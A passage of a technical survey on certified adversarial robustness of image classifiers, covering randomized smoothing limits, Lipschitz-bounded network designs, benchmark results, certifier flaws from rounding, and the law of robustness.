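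Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, give a short proof for noise that is independent and identically distributed across the input numbers. Consider a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the input numbers. The noise changes this sum by about σ√d, while raising every input number by e changes it by e·d. A change e of the order of σ/√d is therefore enough to change the majority answer. The exact bound on the ℓp radius is

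σ/(2√2·d^(1/2−1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For ℓ∞, d = 3,072, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this upper bound is 0.128σ. Gaussian noise certifies 0.042σ, so no noise of this type can certify more than about three times that radius. Noise spread uniformly over a cube certifies a much smaller ℓ∞ radius, below 2√3·σ/d, or 0.0011σ.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. A guarantee that holds for every base classifier requires the noise distribution to change very little when it is shifted by an allowed perturbation. They prove that, for p above 2, the variance of the noise must therefore grow at least like d^(1−2/p) in 99% of the input numbers, which for ℓ∞ means at least in proportion to d. Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with Gaussian noise and 100,000 noisy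 copies requires σ to be at least 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, where pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proves the most general of these results. The noise distribution may vary from input to input, and the only accuracy requirement is that some base classifier can still tell apart any two inputs at distance 1 or more after smoothing. Even under these weak conditions, the certified ℓp radius is at most of order d^(1/p−1/2) for p above 2, and for ℓ1 and ℓ2 it cannot grow with d. Gaussian noise matches these rates up to a constant.

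Other noise distributions can still increase the certified radius by a constant factor. For ℓ1 perturbations, Yang, Duan and colleagues found that adding noise drawn uniformly from a cube certified 43% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 2, compared with 16% for the earlier method based on Laplace noise.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also credits Hayes (2020) and Wu and colleagues (2021) with proofs of this barrier. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) states Wu and colleagues' result that the ℓ2 radius is at most 5/√d times the length that the noise stays below with probability about p_A. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, so the bound is roughly 5σ whatever the dimension d. It rules out an ℓ2 radius that grows with d at fixed σ, but does not imply that the radius shrinks.

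Larger images may allow a larger σ. Cohen and colleagues point out that a photograph remains recognizable under more noise at higher resolution. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels reduces a 224-pixel-wide image to a width of 56 and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. A classifier that starts with this step tolerates four times as much noise as one that takes the smaller image directly, and can have four times the ℓ2 radius. This is consistent with the theorems, because enlarging two images fourfold in each direction also makes them four times as far apart.

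*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) removes directions in which the data hardly vary, then adds noise in the remaining lower-dimensional space.

### Certificates that use more than the vote

All these limits apply to what one can prove from the label probabilities at x alone. The smoothed classifier may be more robust than that, as in the example of the ball, and further measurements can let one prove some of this extra robustness.

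Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues use the derivatives of p_A at x in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. Gaussian smoothing turns any base classifier into a function whose Taylor series converges everywhere, so the full set of derivatives at x determines p_A at every other input. It therefore also determines the exact region where A has more than half the probability. The dimension limits do not apply to this kind of certificate.

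In practice, Mohapatra and colleagues estimate only the gradient. The worst case in the proof, a half-space, has the steepest gradient possible for its p_A, so an estimate showing a flatter gradient rules it out and allows a larger radius. They report substantial gains for ℓ1 perturbations and for ℓ2 perturbations confined to one colour channel, but only small gains for general ℓ2 perturbations. Higher derivatives would add information, but they are harder to estimate from samples.

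Li and colleagues instead measure how often f answers A under a second noise distribution, typically one confined to a smaller ball. If this distribution covered exactly the region where f answers A, the two probabilities would determine that region, and a two-class certificate would be exact. Because the region isn't known in advance, their main theorem assumes only that f is correct almost everywhere in a ball around x that contains a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. Such a ball has a radius of about σ√d. For large enough d, the method then certifies a radius of at least 0.02σ√d.

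This is a fixed 2% of the ball's radius, whereas the share covered by the ordinary sampled certificate shrinks like 1/√d. At d = 150,528 the ordinary share is about 1%, half of what the theorem guarantees. At d = 3,072 it is 6.6%, which is more than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also requires a main noise distribution that places many more samples close to x than Gaussian noise does. Li and colleagues prove that, under the same assumption, no certification method using ordinary Gaussian noise can achieve a radius that grows in proportion to √d.

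Sampling error removes much of the advantage, because testing 100,000 copies cannot prove that f is correct throughout the ball. On networks trained with noisy images, double sampling with the same total number of copies raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the best training methods still did as well or slightly better.

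Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, certify a larger radius by using the Lipschitz constant L of the base classifier's class probabilities. The worst-case classifier in the proof is a half-space, which switches abruptly from class A to class B. If the probability of a class has slope at most L, it needs a distance of at least 1/L to fall from 1 to 0, so the worst case becomes a ramp. The slope of Φ⁻¹(p_c) is then below 1/σ, which makes the certified radius larger. The gain is greatest when p_A is low, and it disappears as σ or p_A grows.

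The theorem is valid, but the measured gains are not certificates, because Delattre and colleagues estimate L near each input by searching for steep slopes, which can miss the steepest. For a ResNet-110 trained with noise of σ = 0.25, the estimate is 25, while the provable bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants is about 3 trillion. For LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, the estimate is 7.9 and the bound is 9, so a rigorous certificate looks feasible there.

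The same paper gives an improvement that needs no assumption about L. Step 4 of the sampling procedure replaces p_B with 1 − p_A, so it certifies nothing if p_A is below ½. Bounding p_A and p_B separately would certify a radius of 0.58σ when p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10. But bounds that hold for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once have to be wide, because each can have a failure probability of only α/1000. Delattre and colleagues merge the unlikely classes, usually leaving only three to five groups to bound, which tightens the bounds without extra computation.

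### Measured accuracy

Smoothing works only if the base classifier recognizes noisy images, and ordinary training does not prepare it to do so. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that, for smoothing with uniform noise on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 was 69.8% with a network trained on noisy images and 10.2% with one trained on clean images, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

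Salman and colleagues improved training further by searching for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier and training the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed images. Attacking the base classifier instead gave worse certificates. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at ℓ2 radii, using the best of several noise levels at each radius.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 2.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
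|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 43 | 22 | 7 | 49 | 19 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2019 | 58 | 38 | 18 | 56 | 28 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | 56 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 23 |

Extra training data raised Salman and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 63% at radius 0.5 but did not help at radius 1.5. Some images have a certified radius of 2, which can exceed the R* of 1.41 because R* limits only the closest pairs of images.

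The added noise causes part of the shortfall from 100% at small radii, because it makes images harder to classify. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the classifier that did best at radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and labelled 67% of unperturbed images correctly. The one that did best at radius 3 used σ = 1 and labelled only 44% correctly, with a certified accuracy of 12% at that radius. *LipNeXt* mentions a later remedy, which removes the noise before classification with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images.

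*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 56.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, with σ = 0.5 and only 2,000 noisy copies per image. So few copies are enough because a radius of 0.14 requires p_A to be only about 0.61.

### Cost per input

With 100,000 noisy copies per image, certifying one image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using a single graphics card from 2018. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 copies. These times fall with newer hardware and rise with larger models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still gives tens or hundreds of thousands of copies as the typical requirement.

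Researchers are now trying to avoid most of these runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* approximates the network near the input with a linear function and uses this approximation to calculate the effect of the noise. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast.

Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate a test that approves or rejects each prediction after one run, without training a new network. The method needs 51 runs per image, including the vote that chooses the label, instead of 2,000. It approves 56% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, compared with 70% for the full certificate. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average, not for any single image. In their experiment, it allows at most 5% of future inputs to be approved when a perturbation has changed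 the answer.

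## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant and the radii they certify today

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of runs per image because it uses no bound on how fast the base classifier's scores change. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a known Lipschitz constant L, so one run gives the certified radius M(x)/(√2·L), with no probability of failure. Training is harder, however, because the network must keep L small and still produce large margins.

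### The constant of a layer

The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L, because each layer multiplies the size of a change in its input by at most its own constant. ReLU has a constant of 1. The constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.

The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) stretches the direction (1, 1) by √45 (about 6.71), the direction (1, −1) by √5 (about 2.24), and every other direction by a factor in between. Dividing W by √45 makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but the layer then shrinks a change along (1, −1) to a third of its length. Ten such layers could shrink a change, and any margin that depends on it, by a factor of 59,049.

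An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector and so avoids this loss. The orthogonal matrix closest to the example has rows (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), a rotation by about 27 degrees. Most designs aim for orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights.

### Penalty, parameterization and manifold optimization

Brau and colleagues sort these designs by whether they impose the constraint in the loss, the layer or the optimizer. Parseval networks, introduced by Cisse and colleagues in 2017, add a penalty to the loss that is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty alone changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. In the example, the small singular value rises from 0.33 to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.9985 in five steps. During training, the classification loss also changes the weights,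 so they end up only close to orthogonal, and a certifier still has to compute a bound on L.

A parameterization instead computes W from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives a 1-Lipschitz layer. The block reflector layer in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

which reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). V can have few columns, so the matrix to invert is small.

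Two earlier parameterizations rely on iterative approximations, which can break the guarantee. SOC truncates an infinite series, so its layers may not be 1-Lipschitz, and LOT uses Newton's method, which can lose orthogonality for badly scaled parameters. The block reflector formula is exact, but a single layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix. It can produce reflections, for example, but a rotation by 27 degrees takes two layers. The Cayley transform, another common formula, can produce this rotation, but Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which excludes all reflections.

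Image networks usually contain convolutions, which compute each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels, using the same weights at every position. Making the small grid of weights orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Block reflector layers therefore apply a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, and make each of these matrices orthogonal. This method requires arithmetic with complex numbers in every layer.

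*LipNeXt* uses manifold optimization, which starts from orthogonal weight matrices and moves only within the set of orthogonal matrices, a manifold. Suppose a weight matrix W is the identity and the gradient of the loss has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3). An ordinary step of size 0.03 would give a matrix with rows (0.97, −0.06) and (0, 0.91), which is not orthogonal. The manifold method keeps only the antisymmetric part of the gradient, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and takes the matrix exponential of −0.03 times this part. The result is a rotation by 0.03 radians, so W remains orthogonal.

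Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, so LipNeXt keeps only the first few terms of their power series. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, three terms give a matrix that stretches vectors by one part in ten million. Over 100,000 such training steps, the error could reach 1%, so LipNeXt resets all singular values to 1 after every pass through the training data.

Nobody has found a way to run this optimization on convolutions directly. *LipNeXt* proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. Its network therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its features by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the features at each pixel with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius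 36/255 drops from 73.2% to 53.6%.

### Which functions these networks can represent

A plain ReLU network whose layers are each 1-Lipschitz cannot represent even the absolute value |x|. The usual construction, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), needs weights (1, −1) in one layer and (1, 1) in the next. Each weight vector has length √2, so the product of the layer norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, although the true constant of |x| is 1. Dividing the output by this bound gives |x|/2, which certifies only half the true distance to zero.

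No other choice of weights would let the network compute |x|. Since |x| has slope 1 or −1 on either side of zero, every layer must pass on changes in the input without shrinking them. An inactive ReLU unit passes on no change, so all units that carry the change would have to be active on both sides of zero, which would make the network linear.

An activation function that sorts its inputs solves the problem. Suppose the first layer computes (x/√2, −x/√2), the activation function puts the larger number first, and the last layer has weights (1/√2, −1/√2). Then the output is exactly |x|, and every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. GroupSort, which Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, sorts numbers within groups, and MinMax is the version with groups of two. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it preserves the length of the vector and of small changes to it.

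Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that GroupSort networks with suitably bounded weights can approximate every Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Their proof uses the fact that the maximum or minimum of two such networks is also such a network. It also requires that, for any two inputs and any two output values the Lipschitz bound allows, some such network takes those values at those inputs.

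To approximate a function f to within ε, fix an input a. For every other input b, choose a network that equals f at both a and b. The minimum of some finite set of these networks stays below f + ε everywhere and equals f at a. Repeat this for some finite set of inputs a, and the maximum of the resulting minima is within ε of f everywhere. Brau and colleagues point out that the theorem bounds the weights in the ℓ∞ norm and does not immediately carry over to the ℓ2 norm.

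Residual layers, which add their input to their output, remove the obstacle without sorting. The convex potential layer computes

x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·max(0, Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, this equals x − 2·max(0, x), which is −|x|. The layer is always 1-Lipschitz. Its derivative is I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀDW, where D selects the active units, and because the eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², those of the derivative lie between −1 and 1.

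Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set. One output is enough for two classes. A network within η of the signed distance function certifies every input to within η of its robust radius, so some network of this kind certifies nearly R* on the whole training set. The theorem does not cover networks with several outputs. It is consistent with Leino's result that piecewise-linear scores cannot match every boundary exactly, because the theorem concerns approximation by networks of unlimited size.

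### Attention

Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention replaces each item of a sequence with a weighted average of all items, and the weights depend on products of pairs of items. For a sequence of two numbers, a and b, with all learned weights equal to 1, the first output is a + p·(b − a), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(b−a))). At a = 0, the slope of this output with respect to a is ½ + b²/4, which is 25.5 for b = 10, about 2,500 for b = 100, and grows without bound as b increases.

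Dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs, but the constant can be large, and multiplying such bounds over many layers soon makes the certificate useless. Replacing the dot products with squared distances or cosine similarity gives a constant that is finite over all inputs, though the bound for squared distances grows with sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

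### Distance units for the ℓ∞ norm

Orthogonal matrices preserve ℓ2 length, so they suit ℓ2 certificates. For ℓ∞, the certified radius of networks built from weighted sums is limited to 1/(2d) on some Boolean data sets. ℓ∞-distance networks avoid that limit because each unit computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b instead of a weighted sum, where w and b are learned. By the triangle inequality, moving x by t in the ℓ∞ norm changes each unit's output by at most t. A network of these units is therefore 1-Lipschitz whatever its weights are, and its certified ℓ∞ radius is half the margin.

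One unit can classify the earlier example, in which the label is 1 only if every bit is 1. With all entries of w equal to 1 and b = 0, the unit computes 1 minus the smallest coordinate for inputs between 0 and 1. Thresholding this value at ½ gives the optimal radius of ½.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares training methods for ReLU networks but omits CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because Lipschitz-based methods are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. So the 35.5% certified accuracy that a verifier proved for a ReLU network at that radius is not the best available.

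### Training for margin

Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network can be certifiable but useless. If training ignores the margins, the certified radii are correct but close to zero. This can happen with cross-entropy, the usual loss function. With two classes and margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m/τ)), where the temperature τ divides the scores. For τ = 0.01, a margin of 0.05 already reduces the loss to 0.007, so enlarging the margin barely lowers the loss further, although the certified radius is only 0.035. For τ = 1, the same margin gives a loss of 0.67, close to the 0.69 at zero margin, so training continues to enlarge the margin.

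A higher temperature τ favours large radii but usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing the scores by τ during training has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 1/τ. Rescaling the scores after training does not change any certified radius, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant L change by the same factor.

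Subtracting an offset ξ from the correct class's score before computing the loss also enlarges margins, because the loss is then small only if the margin is well above ξ. A typical choice for a target radius ε is ξ = √2·L·ε, which is 0.2 for L = 1 and ε = 36/255. With τ = 0.01, a loss of 0.007 now requires a margin of 0.25, which certifies a radius of 0.18.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) introduced GloRo, a method that builds the certificate into the classification. GloRo adds a class whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. If this class has the highest score, the answer is not certified at radius ε. Training with cross-entropy on all the classes, including the added one, therefore rewards answers that are both correct and certified. LipNeXt uses EMMA, a later loss from this line of work, and on ImageNet it trains for up to 1.5 times the test radius.

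Rewarding every increase in margin can waste training effort on images that are already certified. The logit annealing loss, introduced with the block reflector layer, multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class after the offset. Images with a large margin then contribute almost nothing to the loss. In a comparison on CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for margin, and 0.284 with logit annealing. Cross-entropy can therefore produce useful radii, although poor settings risk losing nearly all certificates.

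*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* justifies its new loss with a theorem that if a network of limited capacity has large margins on all training images, its error on new images is low. The theorem implies nothing unless the capacity is below ½. But the bound on capacity is proportional to the average length of the images, and an image whose 3,072 numbers all equal ½ has length 28. For images, the evidence for the loss is therefore experimental.

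Chiron and colleagues propose a rule for choosing L. After each pass through the training data, they compare the network's predicted probabilities with how often it is right, then lower L if the network is overconfident and raise it if the network is underconfident. Runs with four different starting values converged to the same L. The rule gives well-calibrated probabilities, but it is not designed to maximize certified accuracy at a chosen radius. One can still vary the offset for that purpose.

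### Certified accuracies

The table gives ℓ2 results in per cent. BRONet is the network built from block reflector layers, and AOL is Prach and Lampert's 2022 network with nearly orthogonal layers. "Generated" means the training set also included images produced by diffusion models.

| Training data | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
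|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 + generated | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 + generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
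| CIFAR-100 + generated | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 + generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet + generated | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the older AOL network still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower than BRONet's. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. *LipNeXt* attributes this to overfitting on a small data set, and generated images reduced the problem.

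On ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 is only half a percentage point higher than BRONet's. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters but was trained without generated images. A separately trained LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1, where an earlier and much smaller Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified accuracy of 14.2%.

Larger networks do better on large data sets. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making the network deeper stopped helping at about 64 layers.

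Randomized smoothing still certifies more images at these radii, but it requires more computation and its certificates have some probability of failure. Salman and colleagues certified 28% of ImageNet images at radius 2, more than LipNeXt certifies at radius 1. At radius 0.14 (about 36/255), Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% for smoothing, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2%. On CIFAR-10, smoothing with extra training data reached 63% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt reaches 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

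The measured separation of CIFAR-10 allows a radius R* of 1.41 in the ℓ2 norm for every image, and the three radii in the table are only 10%, 20% and 30% of that. If the best certified accuracy of LipNeXt keeps falling at the same rate beyond 108/255, half of the test images would have a certified radius of about 0.49 or more, roughly a third of R*.

The comparison is less clear for the other data sets. Duplicate images with different labels make R* zero for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, but the known duplicates in Tiny ImageNet are too few to account for a certified accuracy as low as 35%. For MNIST, the ℓ∞ separation of 0.737 implies an ℓ2 separation of at least 0.737, so every training image allows an ℓ2 radius of half that, 0.369. A simple network reached a certified accuracy of 95.4% on MNIST at radius 0.3, which is close to what the data permit.

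### Flaws in certifiers

That MNIST result comes from Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking proofs that code meets its specification. In the process, they found flaws in the published GloRo certifier.

One flaw in the GloRo code affected power iteration, the usual method for estimating the spectral norm of a weight matrix W. The method starts from a vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv and rescales it to length 1, then measures how much W stretches it. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. For layers with very small weights, 10⁻⁹ exceeds that length, so the rescaled vector is shorter than 1 and the estimated norm is too small.

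Tobler and colleagues exploited the error with an ordinary MNIST network. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's function unchanged because halving a ReLU's input halves its output. The rescaling produced the false certificates at radius 1.58 mentioned at the start, and attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images.

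Another error made the code certify, at every radius, any input whose scores are all equal. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its robust radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, rounding also made the computed Lipschitz constant zero, and the code then certified every input.

Even a correct power iteration is unsafe, because it approaches the norm from below. For the example matrix, whose norm is 6.7082, power iteration from (1, 0) gives 5, 6.67 and 6.7077. From (1, −1), it stays at 2.24, which would make the certified radius three times too large. Tobler and colleagues therefore use Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces W with WᵀW and takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After undoing the squaring, the estimates are 7.07, 6.73 and 6.7083, all above the true norm.

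Such proofs sacrifice little accuracy on ordinary networks. The verified certifier's certified accuracy was within 0.22 percentage points of GloRo's on all three image data sets tested. The bounds are computed only once per network, which took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding errors

A correct program can still issue false certificates because computers round real numbers. The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* moves an input towards the decision boundary by the claimed radius and then tries many neighbouring floating-point values. It disproved over half of the certificates for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier on MNIST and up to 15% for an MNIST neural network. These rates include perturbations whose computed length is within the radius, but the computer may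 have rounded that length down too. The rates are lower, but not zero, if the attacker must prove that the true length is within the radius.

The paper proposes fixing this by computing interval bounds that allow for rounding in every step of the calculation. Subtracting a small safety margin from each radius is not enough, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data, and attacks can succeed even after subtracting 0.1.

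A certifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates, because the network itself rounds. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that the verified certifier issued false certificates for all three networks of Tobler and colleagues. A network that rounds is not a Lipschitz function, since two arbitrarily close inputs can produce outputs a fixed step apart.

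With 32-bit arithmetic, the danger of false certificates was negligible for these networks. The false certificates were for radii between 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, and a search among real 8-bit images found none at the normal test radii. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. This matters for LipNeXt, which trains in a 16-bit format to gain speed. Brau and colleagues caution that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout the procedure.

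An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors far larger. Murray added a million to the output of every unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted its contribution in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so rounding corrupts the small differences between scores. The network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 at radius 0.3. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of these. Similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network invalidated 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

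Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a bound on how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. It certifies an answer only if the margin exceeds the combined effect of the input change and the rounding. The new certifier rejects all the certificates that the attacks broke and still takes only milliseconds per input. It certifies almost as many images as before, except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovers most of the lost certificates.

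## How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Smooth classifiers that reach R* exist, yet half of the CIFAR-10 test images probably have certified radii below a third of it. One possible reason is that the networks are too small to represent such classifiers. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain assumptions, fitting n data points with a small Lipschitz constant requires about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension. Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters are generally enough.

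### The law of robustness

Suppose the labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and a model with p parameters computes a single score to match them. The labels contain noise, so even someone who knew the whole data distribution could not predict them exactly. Let ν be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. A model whose mean squared training error is ν − ε or less, for some ε > 0, has memorized part of the noise. With high probability over the choice of training data, every such model has a Lipschitz constant of at least

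L ≥ C·(ε/√ν)·√(nd/p),

where C is a constant and logarithmic factors are left out. The inputs are scaled to have length about 1.

If each label is −1 or 1 with equal probability, then ν = 1, and an exact fit has ε = 1. The Lipschitz certificate at a training point is then 1/L, which is at most of order √(p/(nd)). Random points on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions are about √2 apart, so R* is about 0.7. With p = n, the certificate is at most about 1/√d, or 0.018 for d = 3,072, if constants are ignored.

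### Isoperimetry and the proof

The law assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry. This means that every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average:

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that does not grow with d. For example, the first coordinate of a point on the unit sphere ranges from −1 to 1, but its typical size is only 1/√d. Uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property, as do Gaussian distributions, if they are scaled suitably.

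A function with L far below √d is nearly constant on such a distribution. It can separate two large classes only if the distribution is a mixture, such as one with a component for each class. The theorem also covers mixtures if n is large compared with the number of components.

To see where nd comes from, take labels of 1 or −1 set by independent fair coin flips, and a function f fixed before the data are drawn. If the average of f is zero or more, f can equal −1 only where it differs from its average by at least 1, which has probability at most 2·exp(−d/(2cL²)). About half of the n labels are −1, so the probability that f fits them all is at most roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. If the average is negative, the same argument applies to the labels of 1.

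Among N candidate functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N·exp(−nd/L²). A model with p adjustable parameters represents infinitely many functions, but a finite grid of parameter values approximates all of them. With k values for each parameter, the grid has N = k^p points, so ln N = p·ln k. A fit is therefore unlikely unless p·ln k is at least of order nd/L². Rearranging this condition gives the law. For approximate fits, Bubeck and Sellke bound the chance that f correlates with the noise in the labels.

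The law gives the right order of magnitude for the slope. A sum of bumps, one for each training point, fits the labels with a bounded slope and needs n(d + 1) stored numbers. With fewer parameters, one can project the inputs onto p/n dimensions before summing the bumps. The projection multiplies distances by about √(p/(nd)), which raises the slope by a factor of about √(nd/p).

### What each assumption does

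Without label noise, the labels could follow a simple smooth rule. For example, if each label is the first coordinate of its input, a linear model with d parameters fits any number of points with L = 1.

The law also requires the parameters to have bounded size, because a single enormous parameter could otherwise select any function from a long list. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to build a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter and a Lipschitz constant of at most order d^(3/2). The network fits three quarters of n random labels even when n is 2^d/100. If the law held without the bound on parameter size, fitting that many labels would require a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with d.

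Two-layer networks do not need this restriction. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), whatever its weights. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and all other piecewise-linear activations. Each ReLU neuron adds a crease along a hyperplane, and creases on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. The slope of an L-Lipschitz function can jump by at most 2L at a crease, so bounding the Lipschitz constant also limits the weights that matter.

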